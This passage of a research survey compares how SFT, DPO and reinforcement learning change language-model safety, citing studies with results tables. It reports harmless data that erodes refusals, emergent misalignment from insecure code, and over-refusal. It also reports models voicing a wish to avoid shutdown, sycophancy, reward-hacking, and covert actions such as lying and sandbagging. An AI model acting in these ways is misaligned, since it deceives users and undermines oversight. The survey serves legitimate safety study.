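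The wording of the examples also affects how many a model needs. Bianchi and colleagues found that a model trained on harmful requests phrased as questions complied with harmful instructions more often than one trained on harmful requests phrased as instructions.

Tülu 3's developers removed one kind of data at a time from a large, finished mixture and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the rest.

| Training data | Safety average | Knowledge (MMLU) | Maths (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
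|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 93.1 | 62.1 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| Without safety data | 74.7 | 62.0 | 76.9 | 71.0 |
| Without WildChat (real user conversations) | 95.2 | 61.0 | 75.8 | 70.1 |

Removing the safety data lowered the safety score by 18.4 points and barely changed the other scores. The model evidently still learned some refusal from the remaining data, perhaps because GPT-4o wrote many of the answers and declines harmful requests itself. The 2-point gain from removing WildChat could easily be due to chance, since each reduced mixture had only one run.

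A model with a high average safety score can still refuse too many harmless requests. The disguise experiment by Zhang and colleagues showed that Tülu 3 after SFT also declined many plain harmless requests, even though its developers had included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in the training data and found that they helped.

A larger set of harmless lookalikes, meaning harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, may work better. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes WildJailbreak, a training set with harmful and harmless requests in both plain and disguised form. After training on it, a 7-billion-parameter model complied with 1.7 per cent of disguised harmful requests and refused 1.6 per cent of disguised harmless ones. The test requests came from the same collection as the training examples, so the result shows that a model can learn the distinction, but not how widely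 the model will apply it. Still, over-refusal seems to depend more on whether the training data includes harmless lookalikes than on how many refusals it contains.

### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Companies often fine-tune a finished assistant on their own data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, were the first to show that this can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat for one pass through ordinary instruction datasets, then gave the models 330 harmful instructions. The table shows the percentage of responses that received the highest score from a GPT-4 judge on a five-point harmfulness scale.

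| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (text and images) | 0 | 18.8 |

The rates before fine-tuning differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Each dataset's prompt stayed the same before and after fine-tuning, so it can't explain the increases. For comparison, fine-tuning on a hundred openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5's rate from 1.8 to 91.8 per cent.

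Adding safety examples to the Alpaca data only partly restored GPT-3.5's safety. With 250, 500 and 1,000 examples, its harmfulness rate was 21.8, 19.7 and 22.1 per cent respectively, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's original safety came from reinforcement learning on human preferences, which a few hundred examples of refusals may not replace.

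These before-and-after comparisons show that fine-tuning caused the loss of safety, but not why. Alpaca might contain some harmful text, any further training might weaken refusals, or the model might become more compliant because nearly every example shows it answering a request. Fraser and colleagues later found that training on a model's own answers did less damage than training on human-written ones, which is evidence against the idea that all further training is equally harmful.

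### The direction of the change

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of the last explanation, in which the danger comes from the difference between the response the model would have given and the response in the training example. If the model would have refused a request and the example gives a helpful answer, training teaches the model to switch from refusing to complying. This happens with harmful examples, but also with harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses.

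To test the idea, the researchers took 1,000 harmless examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca and used an automated search to reword each instruction so that the model was more likely to refuse it, leaving the answers unchanged. For example, a question about computer viruses and worms became one about two "malicious computer programs". Llama Guard flagged none of the reworded examples as harmful. Llama 3.1 8B refused 34.2 per cent of them before fine-tuning and 1.9 per cent afterwards.

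The next table shows average harmfulness on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Alpaca examples | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Reworded instructions, same answers | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| Harmful requests with harmful answers | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

The models were also more harmful on two other benchmarks after fine-tuning on the reworded data. Keyword matching overstates the loss of safety. It found no refusal phrase in 94 per cent of the 8B model's responses, but the model's score of 2.82 means that many of those responses gave little harmful help.

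Ordinary Alpaca data (first row) had almost no effect here, whereas it had raised Llama 2's harmfulness rate to 16 per cent. Wang and colleagues used newer models, fewer and cleaner examples, and a method that trains only a small set of added weights. Any of these could explain the difference, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide to what a given company's fine-tuning will do today.

The researchers ran several controls, each aimed at a different rival explanation.

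| Comparison | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers, original instructions | Whether the answers do the damage | Harmfulness of 1.00, against 1.01 before training |
| Plain paraphrases of the instructions | Whether rewording alone does it | 16% of responses without a refusal phrase, against 94% for the refusal-seeking rewordings |
| Four rewordings of each request, which the model refused 6, 18, 49 and 88% of the time | Whether a bigger switch does more damage | Harmfulness of 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 |
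| Reworded instructions with refusals as answers | Whether the direction of the switch matters | No usable result |

They also found that a large shift from refusing to answering during training is not enough to undermine a model's safety. In a separate experiment, they inserted alarming keywords into harmless instructions and again kept the helpful answers. With four keywords at the end of every instruction, Llama 3.1 8B initially refused 94 per cent of the instructions, but after training only 5 per cent of its responses to AdvBench lacked a refusal phrase. With the same keywords scattered through each instruction, it initially refused 91 per cent, but after training 69 per cent of its responses to AdvBench lacked a refusal phrase. A single scattered keyword caused few initial refusals and little damage.

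Wang and colleagues explain this as a shortcut. If the alarming words always appear in the same position, the model can learn to ignore that position and keep refusing when they appear elsewhere. When the words are scattered, the model can't learn that rule, so it has to become less inclined to refuse in general. Each placement had one training run, but a gap of 64 points is too large to attribute to the random seed.

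The result missing from the last row of the table matters most, because it would show whether the content of the requests or the practice of complying with them reduces safety. Pairing the same alarming instructions with refusals would keep the content but remove the practice, so the model should stay safe if the practice is the cause. Wang and colleagues tried this with one fixed refusal sentence and with 154 different ones. Both models stopped complying with harmful requests, but the first also refused every harmless request, and the second refused 66.5 per cent of them. A model that refuses this often would pass a safety test whether or not the theory is correct, and the researchers say the question remains unresolved.

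The experiments make it hard to attribute the effect to the answers, the alarming words alone or the act of rewording. But rewordings that draw more refusals also resemble harmful requests more closely, and the model may have learned to answer that kind of request. A fair test would need as many different refusals as answers, and enough ordinary examples to keep the model helpful.

Mixing in other data protected unevenly. When half of a 1,000-example set were ordinary Alpaca examples, only 15 per cent of responses to AdvBench lacked a refusal phrase, compared with 94 per cent for the full reworded set. But adding 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 school maths problems to the full set resulted in 81, 95 and 56 per cent of responses without a refusal phrase, respectively. Such jumps between single runs suggest a lot of chance variation.

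The theory implies that developers may make models less safe when they reduce over-refusal by training them to answer harmless requests that look dangerous, since the same change caused the loss of safety here. WildJailbreak and the Tülu 3 mixture also contain refusals of harmful requests, so the model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding such refusals is the obvious remedy to try, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether it would have prevented the loss.

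The topic of openly harmful data may also matter little. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 300 harmful examples each. Harmful examples on general topics weakened the model's refusal of malicious coding requests more than either of two sets of harmful examples about code. The three sets came from different sources and may differ in other ways, but a developer can't judge from the topic of harmful data which refusals it will weaken.

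### Emergent misalignment

All these experiments measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, but a model with emergent misalignment gives malicious or deceptive answers even to harmless questions. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. Their two controls, summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), show which part of the data matters.

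| User's request in training | Assistant's answer | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Insecure code, with no warning | Yes |
| Ordinary code | Secure code | No |
| Insecure code, for teaching | Insecure code | No |

The secure-code control rules out fine-tuning on code in general as the cause. It also makes it unlikely that fine-tuning simply eroded earlier safety training, since secure code should then have had some effect too. The teaching control is more informative because the model learns to write the same flawed code, but at the user's request, so the answer deceives no one. What the model learns from an answer therefore depends on the request before it, as in the rewording experiments.

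The size of the effect varies greatly between models. Of the models Betley and colleagues tested, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B showed it most clearly. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to eight selected questions before fine-tuning, but did so about 20 per cent of the time afterwards. Its rate was lower on a broader set of questions fixed in advance. Qwen's rate on the selected questions was well below GPT-4o's.

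Later work showed that emergent misalignment does not require insecure code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced much higher rates of it with bad medical, financial and sporting advice, even in some models with under a billion parameters. Tice and colleagues later used the same kinds of advice. However, most of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested did not show the effect consistently, so a study with one model and one seed can easily miss it or make it look more general than it is.

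### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting is a training method that uses the same idea as the teaching control. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning, such as a system prompt telling the model to write insecure code, and removes it at test time. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that this greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, even though the training answers were unchanged.

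They propose that the instruction already makes insecure code a more probable answer, so the loss is smaller and training changes the model's general behaviour less. Wang and colleagues give a similar account, in which damage grows with the size of the change needed to fit the examples. If the explanation is right, the instructions that best bring out the unwanted behaviour, which researchers can test for before any fine-tuning, should give the most protection. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues found this pattern in a separate study the same year.

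A simpler possibility is that the instruction acts only as a cue. It appears in every training example, like the keywords at the end of every request, so the model may learn to misbehave only when it is present. To test this, researchers can compare it with an instruction that also appears in every example but is unrelated to the behaviour. If any fixed cue is enough, both instructions should protect the model. Researchers should also test the finished model with prompts that resemble the training instruction, because users might write something similar.

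### Tracing harm to individual examples

If a few examples do most of the damage, a developer could remove them and keep the rest. Most methods for finding them use gradients. The gradient of the loss on an example points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If $z$ is a training example, $u$ an unsafe response and $\eta$ the size of the step, one step of training on $z$ changes the loss on $u$ by about

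$$\Delta L(u) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L(u)\cdot\nabla L(z)$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, the loss on $u$ falls, and the unsafe response becomes more likely. A cooking question could therefore count as dangerous even though its text is harmless.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, made this practical for a large dataset. They used gradients from only the last four layers of a small model and compressed them. Computing the gradients needed to score all 939,343 examples in the Tülu 3 mixture took about an hour on eight H100s.

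They first tried the method on emergent misalignment. For a misaligned Mistral model, they compared the gradients of insecure and secure code with those of the model's own harmful answers. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure example's gradient was closer to those of the harmful answers 86.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. For a misaligned Qwen model, the figure was 60.4 per cent. Before the insecure-code training, the figures were 43.1 per cent for Mistral and 55.2 per cent for Qwen, so this version of the method would have given a developer little warning.

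The scores also depended on which model's harmful answers the researchers used as the target. With Mistral's answers, the misaligned Qwen model ranked the insecure example higher only 24.7 per cent of the time, far worse than guessing. Both misaligned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, so some of the difference in scores may reflect familiarity rather than harm. Gradient similarity alone is weak evidence that a training example caused a model's behaviour.

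Retraining without the suspected examples is a stronger test than the formula because it measures the outcome directly. The formula describes one small step from one set of weights, but fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, and an example's effect changes during them. Examples can also duplicate or counteract each other, and the small model used to compute the gradients may learn differently from the model a developer wants to train.

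Reddy and colleagues removed the fifth of the Tülu 3 data whose gradients best matched those of unsafe responses from a separate safety dataset. They fine-tuned four models on the rest, with three seeds each. Their controls were the full data, the data without a random fifth, and the data without the fifth that a language-model judge rated least safe. The table gives success rates for the GCG attack.

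| Model | Full data | Random fifth removed | Judge's fifth removed | Traced fifth removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative, and corresponds to a fall of 10.7 percentage points in Qwen. Random removal is the fairer comparison, since a smaller dataset can change safety whatever it leaves out. Compared with random removal, tracing lowered the rate by 15.0 points in Qwen, 9.7 in the small Llama, 6.7 in Olmo and 2.7 in the larger Llama. The traced models also did better than the random controls, by 2.7 to 6.0 points, under a second attack that leads the model towards harm over several turns. The consistent advantage across four models is more convincing than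 any single gap, since several of the gaps are small for three seeds.

Part of the gain might come from the models refusing more requests of every kind. Compared with random removal, tracing raised over-refusal on OR-Bench by about 3 to 5 points in three of the four models and lowered it in Qwen. Compared with training on the full data, over-refusal did not change consistently. All the models refused roughly half to three quarters of the benchmark's harmless requests, so none separates harmful requests from harmless ones well.

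The judge probably performed poorly because much of its filtering was random. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 2 rated 97.4 per cent of the Tülu data safe, so a judge that must discard a fifth of the data soon runs out of harmful examples. Reddy and colleagues broke ties between equal scores at random, and the judge's filter removed nearly the same share, 15.4 to 15.6 per cent, of three very different maths sets.

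Both filters also removed many of the safety training examples. Gradient filtering removed 39 per cent of the WildJailbreak examples and 41 per cent of those from a similar set, including some plain refusals. These examples cover the same subjects as the unsafe responses, which may be why their gradients are similar. The models still became harder to attack, which is surprising because Tülu 3 became much less safe without its safety data. Filtering might work better still if it kept all the refusals.

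In the small Llama, the attack success rate fell from 38.0 to 30.3 per cent as the researchers increased the share of fine-tuning data they filtered out to a fifth, but rose to 39.0 per cent when they removed two fifths.

The retraining result applies to about 188,000 examples together, so it does not show which of them are harmful. Reddy and colleagues noticed that the removed maths examples more often contained failed program runs, and that the removed coding tasks were often simple. They suggest that direct, immediate answers teach compliance, but call these patterns correlations. An easy test of this idea would be to remove only the maths examples with failed program runs, retrain, and compare the result with that of removing the same number of other maths examples.

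## Comparing supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

Reddy and colleagues kept the training method fixed and changed the data. Nobody can keep the data exactly fixed and change the method, because SFT, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning each need their own kind of data. Any comparison of methods is therefore partly a comparison of data, and often the starting models or training lengths differ too.

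### How much of a method's lead comes from its data

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this problem can be. Its method restores refusals in reasoning models by fine-tuning each model on its own responses. The model first responds to harmful prompts that include an added instruction to refuse. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, discards any unsafe responses, and the model is then fine-tuned on the rest without the added instruction.

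SafePath, a rival method, teaches a model to begin its reasoning about harmful prompts with a fixed sentence about safety. It originally used 400 examples, while ThinkSafe draws on SafeChain, a set of about 40,000 prompts. The ThinkSafe paper tests SafePath as published and then again using ThinkSafe's prompts. The table gives the results for Qwen3 8B. The failure score averages the rates of harmful answers on three benchmarks and the rate of needless refusals on XSTest.

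| Training | Failure score |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| SafePath, original 400 examples | 20.7% |
| SafePath, ThinkSafe's prompts | 11.5% |
| ThinkSafe | 4.5% |

In the first comparison, SafePath appears useless and ThinkSafe leads it by 16 points. When both methods use the same prompts, the lead shrinks to 7 points, so more than half of it came from the prompts. The remaining 7 points can't be attributed to the method alone, because SafePath trains on one sentence per harmful prompt and ThinkSafe trains on a whole response. Both methods are SFT, so differences in data can distort a comparison this much even when neither method uses DPO or reinforcement learning.

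The source of the training responses can matter as much as their number. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on responses from a DeepSeek model of similar size, its average score on reasoning tests fell by 22.6 points, compared with half a point when they trained it on its own responses.

They also compared SFT with reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and starting model, Qwen3 0.6B. In the reinforcement learning run, Llama Guard scored each answer for safety.

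| Training | Failure score | Reasoning score | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |

SFT gave the safer model in a seventh of the time, but an instruction to refuse had given it plenty of refusals to learn from. The reinforcement learning run lacked that instruction and its model usually complied, so there were fewer refusals to reinforce. In a third run, the small model learned from a copy of itself that received the instruction, and its failure score fell to 28.9 per cent, about the same as ThinkSafe's. The instruction may therefore explain more of the gap than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning does. Llama Guard also judged harmful answers in the final test, which could favour any method that trains against it. ThinkSafe did equally well when WildGuard filtered the training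 responses instead, so its gain probably doesn't depend on using Llama Guard in both training and testing.

### What early preference training changed

The idea that preference training trades one good quality for another goes back to Anthropic's first assistants. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked people to compare responses in conversations where they wanted help and in conversations where they tried to provoke harmful answers. A reward model trained on only one kind of conversation performed poorly on the other. Assistants trained too heavily for harmlessness gave evasive answers to mildly sensitive questions, often advising the user to see a professional. Larger reward models performed better on the mixture, which suggests that part of the conflict came from models failing to distinguish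 the two kinds of request.

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) compared models with different amounts of RLHF, using 154 sets of test questions written by language models. More RLHF made models more likely to say they wanted to avoid being shut down, and to express stronger political views on subjects such as gun rights and immigration. This surprised many researchers because RLHF was supposed to make models safer. However, the tests measured only answers to short questions, so they don't show how models act when they have tools.

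Perez and colleagues also measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Larger models were more likely to repeat a user's stated opinion, and RLHF did not remove this tendency. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) traced part of the cause to the preference data. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred, and both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so this training was not the only source.

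GPT-4o, a production model, later showed the same weakness. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to it and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. The update changed several things at once, so this explanation is OpenAI's diagnosis, not the result of a controlled test.

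### Adding DPO after SFT

Direct comparisons of SFT with SFT plus DPO are rare, given how popular both methods are. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, ran one in Hausa, a West African language. They translated 10,000 prompts and responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, an English preference dataset, and had people correct 3,000 of them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on either the corrected examples or all 10,000, then applied DPO to each fine-tuned model. Google's Gemini judged the answers to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Every measure in the table is on a scale from 0 to 100.

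| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness | Language quality of answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| SFT, corrected examples | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| SFT, all examples | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse in fluent Hausa and that DPO teaches it when to refuse. DPO sharply cut false refusals, but it also returned nearly every other measure to the untuned model's level, as we'd expect if it had mostly undone the SFT. Results on the harmful prompts can't distinguish between these explanations, because the judge counted every answer from all five models as a refusal. The untuned model got a perfect score largely because its Hausa was too poor for its answers to be useful.

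The helpfulness scores are also inconsistent with the refusal rates. The judge labels each answer to a harmless prompt as helpful, partly helpful or refused, with partly helpful counting as half. A model that refuses 11 per cent of prompts must therefore score at least 44.5 for helpfulness, but the reported scores are 25.5 and 23.5. The other three rows have the same inconsistency. The fall in false refusals may well be real, but its size is uncertain until someone explains the discrepancy.

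Better SFT data might have prevented the false refusals without any DPO. The Hausa training prompts all came from categories of harm, so the models were trained almost entirely on refusals, with few ordinary requests. An SFT model trained this way is a weak baseline for judging DPO. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, varied the share of general data in the safety training of a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. Raising that share from 10 to 50 per cent cut needless refusals from 32.4 to 5.9 per cent, though the test had only 34 prompts.

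The preference pairs may also be poor. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check the English data from which the Hausa set was made. GPT-4o-mini rated 82.2 per cent of the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe, because annotators had only marked which of two responses was safer, and often both were harmful. In Anthropic's older preference data, it rated 87.2 per cent of the rejected responses safe, because people had often rejected them for being unhelpful. Running DPO on such pairs without checking them may train a model to give the less harmful of two harmful answers.

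### When the margin grows and the answers stay the same

Menezes and colleagues tried DPO three times and never got their Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. In the second attempt, on an earlier version of the model, they paired a refusal with the model's own harmful answer to each harmful prompt. Training moved the model's preference towards the refusal in nearly every pair and raised the average margin to 1.03. But when they gave the model 16 new harmful requests to answer, it refused none of them.

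The margin is the quantity inside the logistic function in the DPO loss. It equals a term for the refusal minus a term for the harmful answer, where each term is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the response's current probability divided by its probability before DPO. The margin therefore doesn't show which response is more probable now. In this run $\beta$ was 0.1, and the terms averaged 0.85 for the refusal and about −0.18 for the harmful answer. Dividing by $\beta$ and taking exponentials shows that a typical refusal had become about 4,900 times as probable as before, and a typical harmful answer about a sixth as probable.

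Those changes sound enormous, but they apply to whole responses. Suppose that each response is 50 tokens long and that the change is spread evenly. Each token of the refusal then becomes only about 19 per cent more probable, and each token of the harmful answer about 4 per cent less probable. If the first word of the refusal had a probability of 1 per cent, it now has 1.2 per cent. If the first word of the harmful answer had 90 per cent, it now has 87. The model still starts with the harmful answer, and after that word the rest of the refusal hardly matters. (The lengths and starting probabilities are invented, and the real change may have been uneven.)

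DPO also trains on only two responses per prompt, while a model can write countless others. The model might become less likely to produce the rejected answer and still give a harmful answer in different words. During training it only assigns probabilities to text it is given, so it never has to generate its own first word. Menezes and colleagues therefore advise researchers never to accept a margin between the two responses as evidence of safety without reading what the model writes.

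DPO may still be able to teach refusal despite this failure. The run lasted only 153 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and the margin, which was 1.03, has no maximum. Kumar and colleagues used the same $\beta$ but a learning rate 50 times higher. In a Llama model whose refusals had been removed, ordinary DPO cut harmful answers from about 92 per cent to 22 per cent, averaged over three benchmarks. Their models had previously had safety training, which may have made refusal easier to restore.

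Menezes and colleagues eventually succeeded with SFT on refusals, ordinary data and examples of helpful answers. The finished model refused 97.2 per cent of 218 harmful requests and 9.2 per cent of 184 harmless ones. But the SFT used different data from the DPO attempts, and the best-documented DPO attempt was on the older model, so the result doesn't show which method works better.

The evaluation also exposed a fault in its language-model judge, Claude, which declined to score any answer to two of the six safety questions in one benchmark. The software left those questions out of the average without a warning, and had done the same in eight earlier reports from the project. The two questions were missing for every model, so the comparison was still fair, but it used only four questions. The problem would be worse if a judge declined to score just the most harmful answers, because the least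 safe model's average would then exclude its worst answers. The main refusal test did not use this judge.

### Better answers with almost the same test accuracy

Kumar and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, in which behaviour changed a great deal while accuracy on held-out pairs hardly moved. They tested whether DPO works better when a model is trained on easy pairs before hard ones. A pair counts as easy if the untrained model's answer is closer in meaning to the safe response than to the unsafe one. They divide the pairs into three stages of increasing difficulty. Within each stage, they sample from a pool that begins with the easiest pairs and gradually expands. After each stage, the current model replaces the frozen reference in the DPO loss.

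They trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B, all with their refusals removed, using three seeds for each method. The table averages the rates of harmful answers over the three models and three benchmarks.

| Order of the pairs | Reference replaced between stages | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random (ordinary DPO) | No | 23.5% |
| Fixed, from easy to hard | No | 19.3% |
| Growing pool | No | 13.9% |
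| Three stages, random within each | Yes | 19.1% |
| Three stages, growing pool within each | Yes | 9.9% |

Accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gave the safe response the higher probability, rose by only 1 to 3 points between the first row and the last. The average gap between the two log-probabilities grew about 2.5 times. Accuracy does not depend on the size of the gap, so it did not reflect most of the change. The full method also reduced the average success rate of five jailbreak attacks from 37.4 to 20.9 per cent, with almost no needless refusals on XSTest.

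Where the change occurs within a response may help explain the gain. Kumar and colleagues measured how much DPO had lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the full method lowered it nearly three times as much as ordinary DPO. A prefilling attack skips the point where most refusals begin, so resistance later in the answer should help. Under that attack, the share of harmful answers from Qwen fell from 60.0 to 23.5 per cent.

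The growing pool of training pairs accounts for more of the improvement than replacing the reference model does. The pool also changes more than the order, because pairs that enter early get sampled more often. A control that repeated the easy pairs equally often, but in random order, would separate the effect of order from that of repetition. With ordinary DPO, Qwen's rate of harmful answers on AdvBench averaged 45.9 per cent, but the standard deviation between seeds was 10.3 points. The experiment shows how to improve DPO, but it included no SFT model, so it can't show whether DPO is a better choice than SFT.

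### Safety after training for maths and code

Developers also use SFT and reinforcement learning to teach skills, and either can alter a model's safety as a side effect. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of four finished assistants, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming, using SFT for some copies and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for others. It compared every copy with its starting model on 15 measures, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy, bias and willingness to accept shutdown.

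Averaging the maths and coding results gives 60 comparisons, one for each combination of model and measure. A statistical test classified each comparison by whether the change was larger than 5 percentage points.

| | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Clearly changed | 18 | 3 |
| Equivalent to the starting model | 32 | 47 |
| Unclear | 10 | 10 |

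Safety, factual accuracy and the measures of control, such as accepting correction and not seeking power, changed most under SFT. Of the 60 changes under SFT, 28 were improvements and 30 were deteriorations, so SFT would appear to have almost no effect in an average where the two cancel out. All three clear changes under RLVR were in Llama 3.1 8B, which refused more jailbreaks and endorsed fewer stereotypes but invented more facts.

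The measures of control come from the same question sets that Perez and colleagues used to show the side effects of RLHF. Here SFT changed the scores a good deal, but reinforcement learning barely did. The rewards differ from those in RLHF. A reward for a correct sum does not encourage a model to express opinions about shutdown, whereas a human rater may prefer some opinions to others.

Checkpoints saved during training show when the changes arose. Under SFT, most measures that ended far from the starting point moved away from it steadily. Sycophancy changed early and then partly recovered. The ability to follow formatting instructions kept getting worse, and in one Qwen model trained on maths it had fallen by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint and by 11.8 at the last. Elcock and colleagues conclude that stopping early would not prevent much of the damage, because a lot of it appears by the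 time the model has learned the task. Under RLVR, most measures stayed near the starting point throughout.

Part of RLVR's advantage may come from a penalty for departing from the starting model. This penalty is usually based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. RLVR included such a penalty but plain SFT did not, so the researchers tested its effect by adding a KL penalty to SFT in two of the models.

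| Strength of the penalty | Average size of the change | Clearly changed, of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 points | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 points | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 points | 13 |

The strongest KL penalty halved the average change. It also reduced improvements, because a KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the starting model whether or not the starting model was safe.

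Another part of RLVR's advantage may come from the source of the answers. In RLVR a model learns from its own attempts, which are close to how it usually writes, whereas SFT normally trains it to copy solutions from elsewhere. This would fit the ThinkSafe results and Fraser and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on a model's own answers did less harm than fine-tuning on human-written ones. A direct test would be to run SFT on the correct answers the model produced during RLVR.

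RLVR can also weaken refusals. Lu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on arithmetic, which cut its refusal of harmful requests by up to 18 points. Their model had received far less safety training than the commercial assistants in this study, so its refusals may have been easier to weaken.

### Training a model to agree with itself

A model's own answers may be the least disruptive training data, but they can also pass on its faults. Consistency training uses these answers, without human labels, to encourage a model to answer similarly across related prompts or repeated attempts. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven forms of it on 108 models that they had deliberately given one of four faults. One form samples three answers and trains on the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Another asks the model to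 improve its first draft and trains on the result. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and they ran five seeds for all but the largest.

| Fault | Usual effect of consistency training |
|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | Less of it |
| Emergent misalignment from bad advice | Less of it |
| Reliance on a misleading pattern in the data | Little change |
| Sycophancy | More of it |

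Only 12 to 42 per cent of runs reduced sycophancy, depending on the method, while the two best methods for emergent misalignment reduced it in about three quarters of runs. These figures don't measure the size of the reductions.

Africa and Mani show mathematically that sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score makes a fault more common if faulty answers tend to score higher, and less common if they tend to score lower. Suppose that 60 per cent of a model's answers are sycophantic and the method keeps the best of three. If sycophantic answers always score higher than honest ones, the chosen answer is sycophantic unless all three are honest, which gives 1 − 0.4³, or 94 per cent. If they always score lower, the chosen answer is sycophantic only when all three are, which gives 0.6³, or 22 per cent. A confident, fluent habit such as agreeing with the user is likely to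 score highly.

However, selection explains less than this suggests. When Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on their own answers without selecting among them, much of the reduction in the other faults remained. Selection and redrafting contributed mainly to the increase in sycophancy. Without that control, an effect of ordinary further fine-tuning would have been attributed to the consistency method. The sycophantic models had learned sycophancy by confirming correct answers to arithmetic problems, and were tested on whether they also confirmed wrong ones, so the results may differ for flattery in real conversations.

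### Training against covert actions

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI tried to train against deliberate deception by a capable model with tools, which none of the methods above targeted. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately hides or distorts information that matters to its task. Examples include lying to a user, secretly breaking a rule and doing badly on a test on purpose.

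The study used deliberative alignment, which combines SFT and reinforcement learning. Developers write a short set of principles, in this case against covert action and strategic deception. With the principles in its prompt, a model writes reasoning and answers that apply them. SFT on these outputs teaches the model to reason the same way without the principles in the prompt. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that a judge finds consistent with the principles. Because the study used both stages together, its result can't show which one caused the effect.

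The researchers tested the models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that differed from the training tasks.

| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

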